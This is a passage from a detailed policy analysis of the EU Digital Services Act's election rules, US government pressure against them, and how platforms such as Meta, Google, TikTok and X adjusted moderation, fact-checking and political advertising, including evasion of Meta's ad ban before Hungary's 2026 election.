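In October 2023 Access Now and other groups criticised Breton again, after he wrote to several platforms about the war between Israel and Hamas. They objected that he had not clearly distinguished illegal content from disinformation, which the law treats differently. Their objection resembles the American complaint, but they wanted him to apply the DSA more precisely, not to abandon it.

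The committee nevertheless presents Access Now as an example of a group in favour of censorship. Its evidence is an email that a company employee sent eight weeks after the May 2025 workshop, recalling that the group had asked platforms to remove everything "considered as hateful and harmful". If the recollection is accurate, Access Now wanted platforms to remove some lawful speech. That was not the Commission's position.

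The same employee's notes record a more useful criticism from groups at the workshop, who complained that there was little evidence on whether the election measures were proportionate or effective, and asked platforms for their test results. Both sides of the dispute should want those results, because a measure that reduces the reach of lawful posts is hard to justify if nobody can show that it protects voters.

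Other European groups see American pressure as the greater danger. *US pressure on the Digital Services Act in the Netherlands*, from EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, reports that the House committee called the fine on X a secret "censorship order". The Commission did not order X to delete any posts.

### What American courts would accept

After *Moody v. NetChoice*, American courts would probably strike down some of the election duties if Congress enacted them, especially any duty to make lawful false posts less prominent. A platform could bring the case itself and would not have to prove that the government disliked a particular opinion.

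In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, both passed in September 2024. The plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody campaign advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. The first law restricted people from distributing deceptive election material. The judge blocked most of it soon after Kohls sued, and in August 2025 he held that it violated the First Amendment. He struck down the second law, which required large platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

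The judge rejected even the labelling rule for parodies, finding that the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen of a video like Kohls's and drowned out the joke. The EU's guidelines set no such size requirement, but if Congress made their advice on deepfake labels mandatory, someone would probably challenge that too.

These rulings explain why many Americans see the duties as censorship, but they don't settle whether the duties are wrong in Europe. EU courts have yet to rule on a platform's election duties. They would ask whether a restriction on free expression was lawful, necessary and proportionate, so the lack of evidence on whether the duties work is a legal problem for the Commission as well as a political one.

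### Pressure from Washington

Critics of the House reports reply that the US government pressures platforms too. In *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction*, the American advocacy group Public Knowledge responded to a House hearing on 3 September 2025 about Europe's threat to American speech. The group argued that Congress would do more for Americans by dealing with censorship at home.

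Jamie Raskin, the House Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, made a similar point by submitting for the hearing record a news report about Meta paying $25 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump. Trump had sued over the suspension of his accounts after the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and Meta agreed to pay in January 2025, days after he returned to office. Under *Moody*, Meta would have had a strong argument that the suspension was its own protected choice. Meta was paying a president whose officials regulate it, but the payment does not prove coercion, since companies settle weak claims for many reasons.

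A more direct example came in October 2025, when Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal. Officials said the app endangered agents, while its developer said it was protected speech. Whoever is right, the link between the government's demand and the removal is closer than the House committee found in most of its European examples.

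Both governments can put improper pressure on platforms, so none of this makes the Commission's conduct better. But it weakens the US government's claim to be defending a principle, as do some of its methods, such as the State Department's December 2025 ban on Breton entering the United States.

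## How has the US government put pressure on the EU and on companies?

The US government has opposed the DSA and its supporters with trade threats, visa bans, consumer law, congressional subpoenas and a filing in an EU court. So far it has threatened much more than it has done. Its firmest penalty came in December 2025, when the State Department barred five people from the country. The trade threats have mostly been about taxes and competition law, and only in small part about the election duties.

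### Trade threats

The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the president put import taxes and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices the government finds "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The US Trade Representative runs the investigations. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any trade agreement, so the government would not have to prove that the DSA treats American companies worse than others. That would be hard to prove, since the user threshold is the same for all companies and the two largest DSA fines were against Temu and AliExpress.

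In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, a month after taking office, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines on American companies. He also asked them to find out whether EU or British policies pushed those companies to moderate content or undermine free speech. This second request covers the DSA, although most of the memorandum is about taxes.

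Washington had used Section 301 as a bargaining chip before. In 2020 and 2021 it announced 25% duties over several countries' digital taxes and immediately suspended them to negotiate. It reached agreements with all those countries in autumn 2021 and never collected the duties, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025).

The EU and the US reached a trade deal in late July 2025 and set it out in a joint statement on 21 August. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement does not mention the DSA, and the Commission insisted that its digital rules had not been up for negotiation. Two weeks later, after the Commission fined Google in an antitrust case, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation into European digital policies (Fortnam (2025), in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google,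 Apple fines*).

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, read the deal more broadly than the Commission did. On 10 December 2025, five days after the fine on X, he said it contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The August statement is worded more loosely, so each side can say it has kept its word.

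On 16 December Greer's office threatened to use "every tool" against major European service companies if the EU did not stop "harassing" American ones. Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reported that the targets included DHL, Siemens and Spotify, and that the US government was considering a Section 301 case that could end in fees or restrictions. The French AI lab Mistral was also a target, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. None of these companies has a role in enforcing the DSA. Presumably Greer's office hoped they would complain to their own governments. It added that it would treat other countries the same way if they copied the EU.

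Section 301 became more important in 2026. On 20 February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and in March Greer's office opened two sets of investigations that included the EU, one into excess manufacturing capacity and the other into forced labour (Wiley Rein's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity* (2026)). As of May, USTR's official list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, had no entry for EU digital rules.

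Greer seemed to prefer talks at that point. In April he told a House committee that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). He also said his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on competition, with the Commission "really for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, quotes the remark and sets out how a Section 301 case against that law could work if the talks failed.

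Despite the talks, Trump made threats again in June 2026, when he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 21 July, Foo (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that 25 members of Congress had written to Trump to request trade investigations. Their letter covered both the Digital Markets Act and the DSA (Stanciuc (2026), *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

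Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). On 24 July Trump announced that the United States would open a formal investigation into EU trade practices, and wrote that his country was not a "piggybank" for Europe. Greer's office does not appear to have opened the investigation by early December. Trump cannot use Section 301 to impose tariffs over the fines unless the office opens it and finds against the EU.

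Only one of these threats, in December 2025, came soon after a DSA decision, and even then Greer's office was also complaining about other fines and directives, as TechInformed noted. The threats are therefore weak evidence of whether Washington would start a trade fight over election rules alone. The Commission still designated ChatGPT five weeks after Trump's July announcement.

### Visa bans

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would restrict visas for foreigners "responsible for censorship of protected expression in the United States". His two examples were foreign officials threatening to arrest people for posts they wrote on American soil, and officials demanding that American platforms adopt global moderation policies. The House Judiciary Committee makes the second complaint about the DSA in almost the same words.

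The legal basis is a clause of the Immigration and Nationality Act that lets the secretary of state exclude a foreigner whose entry could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. Under this clause, the secretary may not exclude a serving foreign official solely for statements or beliefs that would be lawful in the United States. The secretary can exclude anyone else on those grounds only after personally deciding that a compelling foreign policy interest requires it.

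Rubio used the policy first against Brazil, revoking the visa of Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes in July 2025. In August he told American diplomats in Europe to lobby governments to change or repeal the DSA. The first bans over European rules followed on 23 December, 18 days after the fine on X. They covered five people:

- Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who wrote to Musk before the Trump interview.
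- Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against hate and false claims on social media.
- Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers by their risk of spreading disinformation.
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

Rubio accused Breton and four others of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. The accusation fits Breton best, because he had held power over the platforms and had publicly mentioned penalties. The other four had no such power. HateAid is a "trusted flagger" under the DSA, so platforms must deal with its reports of illegal content first, but they still decide what to do with them. Advertisers may use or ignore the Global Disinformation Index's ratings. Under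 the test in *NRA v. Vullo*, a campaigner who asks a platform to delete something is persuading it and cannot coerce it.

The Commission and the French and German governments condemned the bans. Only Ahmed could immediately challenge his ban in court, because he is a permanent resident of the United States with an American wife and child, and the ban put him at risk of deportation. He sued in New York on 24 December, and the next day a federal judge barred the government from arresting or detaining him while the court heard the case. The order did not settle whether the policy was lawful.

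The others would have a much weaker case. Foreigners abroad have no constitutional right to enter the country, and the Supreme Court held in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) that judges should accept a visa refusal if the government gives a genuine reason that is legitimate on its face. Americans who want to hear a banned speaker in person can sue, but courts apply the same lenient test to the government's decision.

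A less publicised measure may affect companies more. In a cable of 2 December 2025, the State Department told consular staff to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety, and to refuse anyone they found responsible for censoring protected speech. Platforms need people with this experience to follow the Commission's election guidelines, and may now have trouble bringing them to their American offices.

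### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

On 21 August 2025, the day of the joint trade statement, Andrew Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Signal and X. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law. He warned the companies that they might break that law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy and security to satisfy a foreign government. He named the DSA and two British laws, and invited the companies to meet his staff.

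His argument rests on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It works in four steps:

1. A company makes promises to its American users, for example that their messages are encrypted or that it moderates posts under its own rules.
2. A foreign law, or the company's guess at what foreign officials will want, leads it to change the service.
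3. The company applies the change to Americans as well, perhaps because one worldwide policy is cheaper.
4. The change may then be deceptive, if it breaks the promise or if users would not expect a foreign government to be behind it. It may also be unfair, if it harms users who gain nothing from it.

The theory is sound for encryption. A company that advertises that only the sender and recipient can read a message, and then secretly builds in access for a foreign government, has misled its customers about something they care about. The FTC has brought cases over false security promises for years.

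The deception argument is much weaker for content moderation. To prove deception, the FTC must identify a statement or omission that would mislead a reasonable user about something important to them. Most platforms' terms say that they may remove posts, change the rules and follow the laws of other countries. Users who have accepted these terms would struggle to say what the company had promised. A platform that advertised itself as a home for free speech while quietly applying European rules to Americans would be more vulnerable to a deception claim.

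Unfairness is even harder to prove. The FTC must show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It has mostly used this power in cases where people lost money or had their data exposed. Users lose something when fewer people see their posts, but a court might not consider that a substantial injury, and the company would argue that other users benefit from seeing less false information.

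The FTC would also have to prove that the DSA caused companies to change their rules. The best document for this is the internal paper in which TikTok calls the DSA the "primary motivation" for revising its worldwide rules, but TikTok was not among the companies Ferguson wrote to.

The First Amendment is the largest obstacle for Ferguson. Under *Moody*, a platform's choices about what to show in its feed are its own speech, and it is not obvious that its reasons for those choices change this, even if it wants to avoid trouble with EU regulators. Ferguson can punish a company for a false promise, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims, but he probably cannot punish one simply for applying a moderation rule he dislikes. His letter also has several of the features that made the New York regulator's conduct suspect in *Vullo*, since it came from an official with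 power over the recipients and mentioned legal consequences. He would argue that a regulator may tell companies how he interprets the law.

Ferguson did not accuse any company of a breach, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. But Meta and X are already under FTC privacy orders, so they could face penalties for privacy or security failures that violate those orders. Meta paid $5 billion and Twitter, now X, paid $150 million to settle charges that they had violated earlier orders.

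### Subpoenas and bills in Congress

Congress can require companies to provide documents to help it write laws, and can hold those that refuse in contempt. For two years, the House Judiciary Committee has used this power to get companies' correspondence with foreign regulators. This has let it publish European documents that the Commission treats as confidential, including its decision against X. Officials and compliance staff now have to assume that anything they write to each other could appear in a committee report. Some will write less down, which would make it harder to check later whether the Commission made improper requests.

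Legislation has moved more slowly. The *No Censors on our Shores Act* would write part of Rubio's policy into law by barring or deporting foreign officials who suppress speech that the First Amendment protects. It does not appear to have been enacted. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

The House's subpoenas lapse on the same day. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and committee Democrats have already published a rebuttal of the Republican reports, so they are unlikely to renew the demands for European correspondence. They could instead subpoena companies about what Ferguson's office or the White House has asked of them. The documents already published will remain available to anyone who sues a platform.

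The change of control will not affect the other means of pressure much. Trump's officials decide visas, tariffs, consumer cases and court filings, and Congress could take those powers away only with his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Republicans who want to press the EU will probably rely more on the administration, as the 25 lawmakers did in July.

### The Justice Department at the EU court

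Musk and his companies challenged the €120 million fine in three cases, which the EU's General Court registered on 16 February 2026. Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings brought another, and X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings brought the third together (Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to join Musk's case (T-121/26) and the joint one (T-114/26).

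The legal basis is Article 40 of the Court's Statute, under which a state outside the EU may take part if it can "establish an interest in the result of the case", which EU members do not have to do. If the Court lets the United States in, the US may only support Musk and X's request to annul the decision.

In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the Department of Justice gives two main grounds. The first is jurisdiction. Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, accused the Commission of reaching for American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The second is the corporate veil, the principle that a company is legally separate from its owners, who are generally not liable for what it does. The department objects that the Commission treated Musk personally as part of the "provider" of X and drew in his American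 companies that have nothing to do with the platform.

Neither ground is about free speech. The department does not call the fine censorship in its announcement, although other officials have, and ADF International, one of X's backers, calls the DSA a censorship law in the headline *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). The omission makes sense because the fine concerned a badge, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and the First Amendment has no legal force in the EU's courts in Luxembourg.

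Even the companies say little about free speech. In the third case, which the US application does not mention, X.AI Holdings relies on eight arguments. The summary in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) mentions free speech once, in the fifth argument, where the company says the Commission interpreted the ban on deceptive design in a way that conflicts with the DSA's aim of promoting free speech. The first three arguments are about who can be liable for X.

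Shumate's point about jurisdiction is weak for X itself, which serves millions of Europeans through an Irish company, but it is stronger for the American owners. In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a parent company for what a subsidiary does if the two act as one economic unit. X.AI Holdings argues that this doctrine is an exception that the DSA does not contain, and that the Commission did not prove that the companies formed one unit. The Commission has a practical reason to want the doctrine, because without it a rich owner could keep fines small by putting the platform in a company with little income. Judges have not yet ruled on any fine under the DSA, so the question is open.

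If Musk won on this ground, the election duties would remain in force. X would still have to assess its risks, and the Commission could issue a new decision against the right company. But the maximum fine would be smaller, because it is a share of turnover and the Court would have counted fewer companies' revenue. That would make fines a weaker threat for breaches of every other duty, including those on elections.

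The General Court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026 whether to let the United States intervene. During Trump's first term, the EU courts refused a US request to support Apple against an order to pay Ireland €13 billion in tax. American officials will have to explain why their interest is more direct this time, when the fine is far smaller and the companies can defend themselves. Members of a researchers' coalition have also asked to intervene, in support of the Commission on access to data (Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *CITR Members Intervene in DSA Court Case to uphold Data Access*).

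Washington may also have chosen this case to help an ally. The Associated Press reported that it was the second time in three months that the department had stepped in for one of Musk's companies. In July it had sought to join a lawsuit in Mississippi over gas turbines at a data centre owned by his AI company, xAI. But a government worried about the precedent would also have had to choose this case, because it is the first DSA fine to reach the Court. Asked about the trade talks, a Commission spokesman said that "nothing will change because of a DSA case".

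### The squeeze on a company

A platform subject to both governments can follow most of the EU's election rules without much risk in the United States. It risks conflict with the US government when it applies a European rule about lawful posts to Americans, and with the EU when it drops a rule everywhere to satisfy the US government.

| What the company does | Position in the EU | Position in the US |
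|---|---|---|
| Shows European voters official voting information | Follows the guidelines | Little risk |
| Opens its ad archive and public data to researchers | Required | Little risk under the FTC theory, since no American loses a post |
| Demotes election disinformation in the EU only | Follows the guidelines | Low legal risk, with possible questions from Congress |
| Demotes the same posts worldwide | Does more than the DSA requires | The FTC theory applies, though weakly |
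| Weakens encryption worldwide for a foreign government | The DSA does not require it | High risk if the company has promised encryption |
| Stops demoting such posts worldwide | Has to show that other measures work as well | Little risk |
| Gives regulators' letters to Congress under subpoena | Strains relations with the Commission | Required |
| Brings foreign moderation staff to the US | Helps with the staffing advice | Visas may be refused |

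In theory, separate rules for Europe avoid most of the conflict, but some posts written in the US are read in Europe. If an American writes something false about a French candidate and the platform demotes it only for readers in France, the American loses some readers because of European law. Ferguson's argument is about foreign rules that companies apply to people outside the foreign jurisdiction, and it is unclear whether that includes this writer. A company could reasonably go by the reader's location, as platforms already do when they apply national laws on illegal posts.

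A company's explanation of its rules can be as risky as the rules themselves. If its public risk report says it tightened its worldwide terms because of the DSA, it pleases the Commission but gives the FTC evidence of cause that the agency would otherwise have to find itself. If it says the new terms were its own idea, it is safer in Washington, but the Commission may ask what it has done about the risk. Telling American users that European law shaped a rule would make a charge of deception much harder to bring, but it would also confirm the complaint that Congress has been trying to prove with subpoenas.

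## How have platforms changed their moderation rules?

A company that answers to both EU and US authorities can apply one strict election rule worldwide, apply one loose rule worldwide, write separate rules for each region, or withdraw a feature from the market where the rules are hardest to follow. The largest platforms have used all four approaches, but since January 2025 they have mostly applied European requirements only in Europe. The clearest example is political advertising, which Meta and Google stopped selling in the EU in autumn 2025 but still sell in the United States.

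### What decides the choice

The difficulty of running two systems depends on the feature. Meta works with different fact-checking organisations in different countries, so it can drop them in one place and keep them in another. Advertising is also easy to divide, because buyers choose where their ads appear. A recommender system is much harder to split, because engineers would have to train, test and maintain a second version. Meta already has some election rules for named countries. Its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* policy bars ads in the United States, Brazil, India, Israel, Mexico and the United Kingdom from discouraging people from voting or claiming victory too early.

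Separate rules also require platforms to know where users are, and platforms usually have to guess. Meta's voting reminders in the United States include a button for people whose state the company got wrong. A wrong guess does little harm there, but it matters more when location determines whether someone sees a warning label or a banned advertisement.

Companies also compare penalties. The EU can impose very large fines, while American officials rely on consumer cases, subpoenas and visa refusals, which are hard to predict. If both threats are credible, the safest choice is to set separate EU and US rules for any feature the company can afford to split. Withdrawing a feature from a market makes sense when it earns little there and mistakes could be expensive.

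Separate rules work less well when content crosses borders. An ad reaches only the places its buyer pays for, but a post can spread anywhere people understand its language. Irish voters probably see more American political posts than Hungarian voters, so a loose American rule would affect an Irish election more than a Hungarian one.

### Fact-checkers and user notes

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, under which outside organisations judged whether posts were true, and replace it with Community Notes. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation, explains how the notes work. Volunteers write notes to add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with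 each other have found it helpful. That month Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech worldwide.

Meta kept its fact-checkers in the EU, but its commitment to them looks weak. The Oversight Board cites media reports that the company renewed fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026 with less money. When the Board asked whether Meta's list of countries with fact-checkers would stay accurate, Meta replied that it was "subject to change periodically". As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced what will happen to the European contracts in 2027.

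In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta wants the notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, but the Oversight Board urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them.

Meta cited the size of its American programme to support the expansion. After a year and a half, the programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published more than 50,000 notes, which over 200 million people saw in July alone. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is about 0.036 published notes per contributor. The ratio is low partly because a few people do most of the work in volunteer projects, and partly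 because the requirement for agreement blocks many notes. On X, only around 10% of the notes people write are published.

A better measure is how many known falsehoods get a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. One of the posts without a note falsely claimed voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its American fact-checking programme, and that its notes are newer than X's. Meta could be labelling more posts while missing most of those AFP checked, because volunteers may pick different posts from the ones professionals check. AFP's choices are also not a neutral sample. Still, a system that misses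 97% of the false posts AFP identified is a poor substitute for professional fact-checking.

Meta would find it hard to drop fact-checkers in the EU because the Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend fact-check labels. Meta would have to show that its Community Notes work as well as those labels. The Oversight Board also advised Meta not to introduce the notes at first in countries with a history of large disinformation networks. Romania, where networks of fake accounts operated on TikTok, could be one of them.

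Google and X never fully adopted the fact-checking model. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into search results or YouTube videos. It has stayed in the disinformation code and reported under it on measures for elections in the Czech Republic, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal in the second half of 2025. X left the code in 2023 and relies on user-written notes. Each company chose a single worldwide approach that falls short of what the Commission wanted, and the Commission has not fined either of them for it.

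### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok has kept most of its election measures, including a worldwide ban on political advertising that dates from 2019, before the Commission proposed the DSA. The ban also covers payments to creators for supporting or opposing a politician. Before Estonia's local elections in October 2025, TikTok added a notice to the app with links to the elections office and to its fact-checking partner, Lead Stories (TikTok, 2025). It also gave the Estonian regulator a dedicated channel for reporting content.

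TikTok promised much the same for South Africa's local elections in November 2026, although the DSA does not apply there. TikTok (2026) described a dedicated task force and work with fact-checkers and electoral commissions. The company seems to treat these measures as ordinary practice in many countries, so their presence in the EU is weak evidence that European law caused them.

TikTok's American service is now under separate, US-based ownership. The *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, from the University of Pittsburgh's Pitt Cyber, dates the deal to January 2026 and records two other changes that moved platforms towards the American approach. In April 2025 TikTok announced Footnotes, its own version of user-written context. In September 2025 YouTube said that creators it had banned for breaking its rules on Covid-19 or elections could return.

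### Why Meta and Google stopped political ads in the EU

The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which is separate from the DSA, took full effect on 10 October 2025. As Digital Watch's *Meta to pull all political ads in EU* explains, platforms must label political ads and show who sponsored them, which election or issue they concern, how much the sponsor paid and how the sponsor targeted them. To target these ads, advertisers may use only personal data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political ads.

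Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and did so on 22 September 2025. It argued that the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to identify such ads reliably. Meta followed on 6 October. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta complained of "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. It said it could either offer an advertising product that worked badly, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it, or stop. Politicians could still post for free. Meta's ban also covers social issues, so a charity can't pay to promote a message about migration or climate policy.

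The complaint about uncertainty had some basis. Hungary still had no working authority to enforce the regulation when it voted in April 2026, six months after the rules took full effect. But Meta already checked political advertisers' identities, published who paid, and kept the ads in a public archive for seven years, so the transparency duties can't have been entirely new to it. The limits on targeting were probably the larger obstacle, because the regulation may undercut a business model that relies on user data (University of Technology Sydney, 2026).

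Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU because it decided that a separate version that complied with EU law was not worth building. It kept selling them elsewhere, so the law changed what Europeans could buy without affecting American campaigns.

### What happened in Hungary

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 was an early test of the withdrawal. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) concluded that paid influence had moved into less visible forms, such as undeclared ads, pages that hid their backers, fake accounts and payments to influencers. After the ban, one pro-government movement spent at least €200,000 on 183 new ads on Meta's services. Meta later classified 84% of them as political, often after many people had seen them.

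Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement Gap*, followed four Facebook pages that ran 662 ads aimed at a single constituency of about 76,000 voters. One page, "Kutyakalandok" (Dog Adventures), appeared about two months before the vote and used AI-generated cartoons to promote a small satirical party's candidate and criticise the candidate of Tisza, the main opposition party. The satirical party denied any connection to the page. The researchers inferred that its unknown operators wanted to split the opposition vote and help the governing party, Fidesz. The Tisza candidate won the seat.

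The operators got around Meta's ban by posting the same videos repeatedly. They ran up to 17 ads for one video at once, so that removing one left the others running. When an ad ended, they usually posted the video again under a new number. In 111 of 116 cases, the replacement appeared the same day or the next. The archive doesn't always show whether Meta removed an ad or it expired, so Meta may not have removed all 111 of the replaced ads. Either way, the operators kept coming back for 50 days.

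Meta responded to reports in under a day on average, and within one or two hours on election day. But it dealt with each ad separately and did not link identical videos or act early against the page behind them. Researchers also reported a small sample of 15 ads to Google that were nearly identical to ones Meta had removed. Google did not reply in writing or take any of them down.

Liberties reports that 6.8 million users saw ads from a profile that used a Russian businessman's photograph and spent only about €5,000. Facebook had about 7.1 million monthly users in Hungary, according to the *Report by the Digital Services Coordinator in Hungary* (2026) from NMHH, the country's media regulator. €5,000 is unlikely to have reached almost all of them, so the 6.8 million figure probably counts the same person again for each ad.

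The withdrawal also made campaigns harder to study. When Google removes an ad for breaking its ban, it also takes the ad out of its public archive, so researchers cannot reconstruct what voters saw. Liberties found no comparable pattern of evasion on YouTube or TikTok, but warned that this might only mean outsiders could see less there.

Even so, journalists at Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, described the ad ban's overall effect as positive, according to UTS, although some people had feared it would silence opposition parties. One likely reason is that a ban on ads takes the most from the side that can afford the most ads, and Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) describes a government that dominated the country's information space. The effect could be the opposite in a country where a new party relies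 on cheap online ads to become known.

A year after the withdrawal, the European Commission began to review the regulation. It listed "legal clarity" and easier compliance among the aims of its November meeting, which suggests that it accepts part of the companies' complaint. It does not appear to have published the outcome by early December. Clearer definitions might persuade Google to return, but Meta would still object to the targeting limits unless the EU changed the law itself.

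### The US midterms and European elections compared

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the same companies published plans that looked similar to their European ones in some ways and very different in others.

| Measure | US midterms, November 2026 | EU elections, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political ads on Meta and Google | Sold, with the sponsor named and a public archive | Banned, though many reached Hungarian voters |
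| Political ads on TikTok | Banned | Banned |
| Correcting false posts on Meta | Community Notes | Professional fact-checkers |
| Official voting information | Meta, Google and TikTok | TikTok in Estonia; two unnamed companies promised it in Hungary |
| Outside researchers' access to data | At the company's discretion | A legal right under the DSA |

Meta (2026) planned to block new political ads in the final week of the campaign because opponents might not have time to answer them. It required advertisers to disclose some uses of AI and still removed false information about when, where and how to vote. Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, described similar rules at Google on ads and false voting information. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok outlines US election preparations*, reported that TikTok had set up a "Mission Control Center" to watch for threats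 and was working with its security partner, Oracle, to protect Americans' data.

Many of these measures match the Commission's guidelines, although American law does not require them. Meta, for example, has shown voting reminders for years. A company's use of a measure in Europe therefore does not prove that it adopted the measure under pressure from the Commission.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, assessed Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok before the 2026 US midterms. ISD's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that the platforms had added AI features, some only months before the vote, and disclosed little about how they worked or how far they had replaced human moderators. The companies had also cut back fact-checking and their safety teams. ISD contrasted the US with the EU, where the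 law lets vetted researchers demand data. The assessment covers policies, public commitments and product features, so it is better evidence of how well the companies had prepared than of how well they protected voters.

European rules do not guarantee good results either. EDMO Ireland's *New report examines if tech companies acted to protect Ireland's 2025 presidential* (2026) describes how researchers reported posts that seemed to break the platforms' own rules. The platforms acted on half of the reports overall, but on only 13 of the 85 about electoral disinformation, all of them on Instagram or TikTok. The researchers may have misread the rules in some cases, but platforms repeatedly could not explain their inconsistent decisions. Companies were able to decline most of the reports about electoral disinformation, which is hard to reconcile with the American claim that the DSA makes them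 remove whatever Europeans call disinformation.

Companies made disputed decisions in both the US and Europe. On 17 October, Meta suspended a major political Instagram account for hours during a push for early voting and blamed a mistake, according to McSherry's *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (2026). In Hungary, the complaint came from the governing party, Fidesz. Its campaign chief said that Facebook users could not "like" the party's posts, The Record reported. Fact-checkers disputed this, and Meta denied restricting the prime minister's accounts.

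Some American pressure is for stricter rules. Two weeks before the midterms, senior Democrats in Congress asked social media companies and AI developers for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). Their requests overlap heavily with the Commission's guidelines. From January 2027, Democrats will be able to subpoena companies that ignore such requests.

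### Does EU law set the rules worldwide?

American critics argue that companies adopt Europe's rules everywhere because following one set of rules is cheaper than following two. The main changes to platforms' moderation rules since 2019 give this claim limited support.

| Change | Choice | Relation to EU law |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok bans political ads, 2019 | One strict worldwide rule | Came before the DSA |
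| X leaves the disinformation code, 2023 | One loose worldwide rule | Went against the Commission's wishes |
| TikTok revises its Community Guidelines, 2024 | One strict worldwide rule | TikTok named the DSA as its main reason |
| Google declines to build in fact-checks, 2025 | One loose worldwide rule | Went against the Commission's wishes |
| Meta ends US fact-checking, 2025 | Separate rules by region | EU programme continues |
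| Meta and Google end political ads in the EU, 2025 | Withdrawal from one market | Affects the EU only |

Only TikTok's revised guidelines clearly fit the claim. In the two cases where companies changed an existing service to suit one side of the Atlantic, the change applied only there. Those cases involved fact-checking and advertising, which are easy to run differently in each country. They are weak evidence about recommender systems or the wording of moderation rules, such as TikTok's guidelines, which are harder to split. Public announcements also leave out small changes, and while Congress is collecting evidence, a company has good reason not to disclose a worldwide rule it adopted to satisfy the EU.

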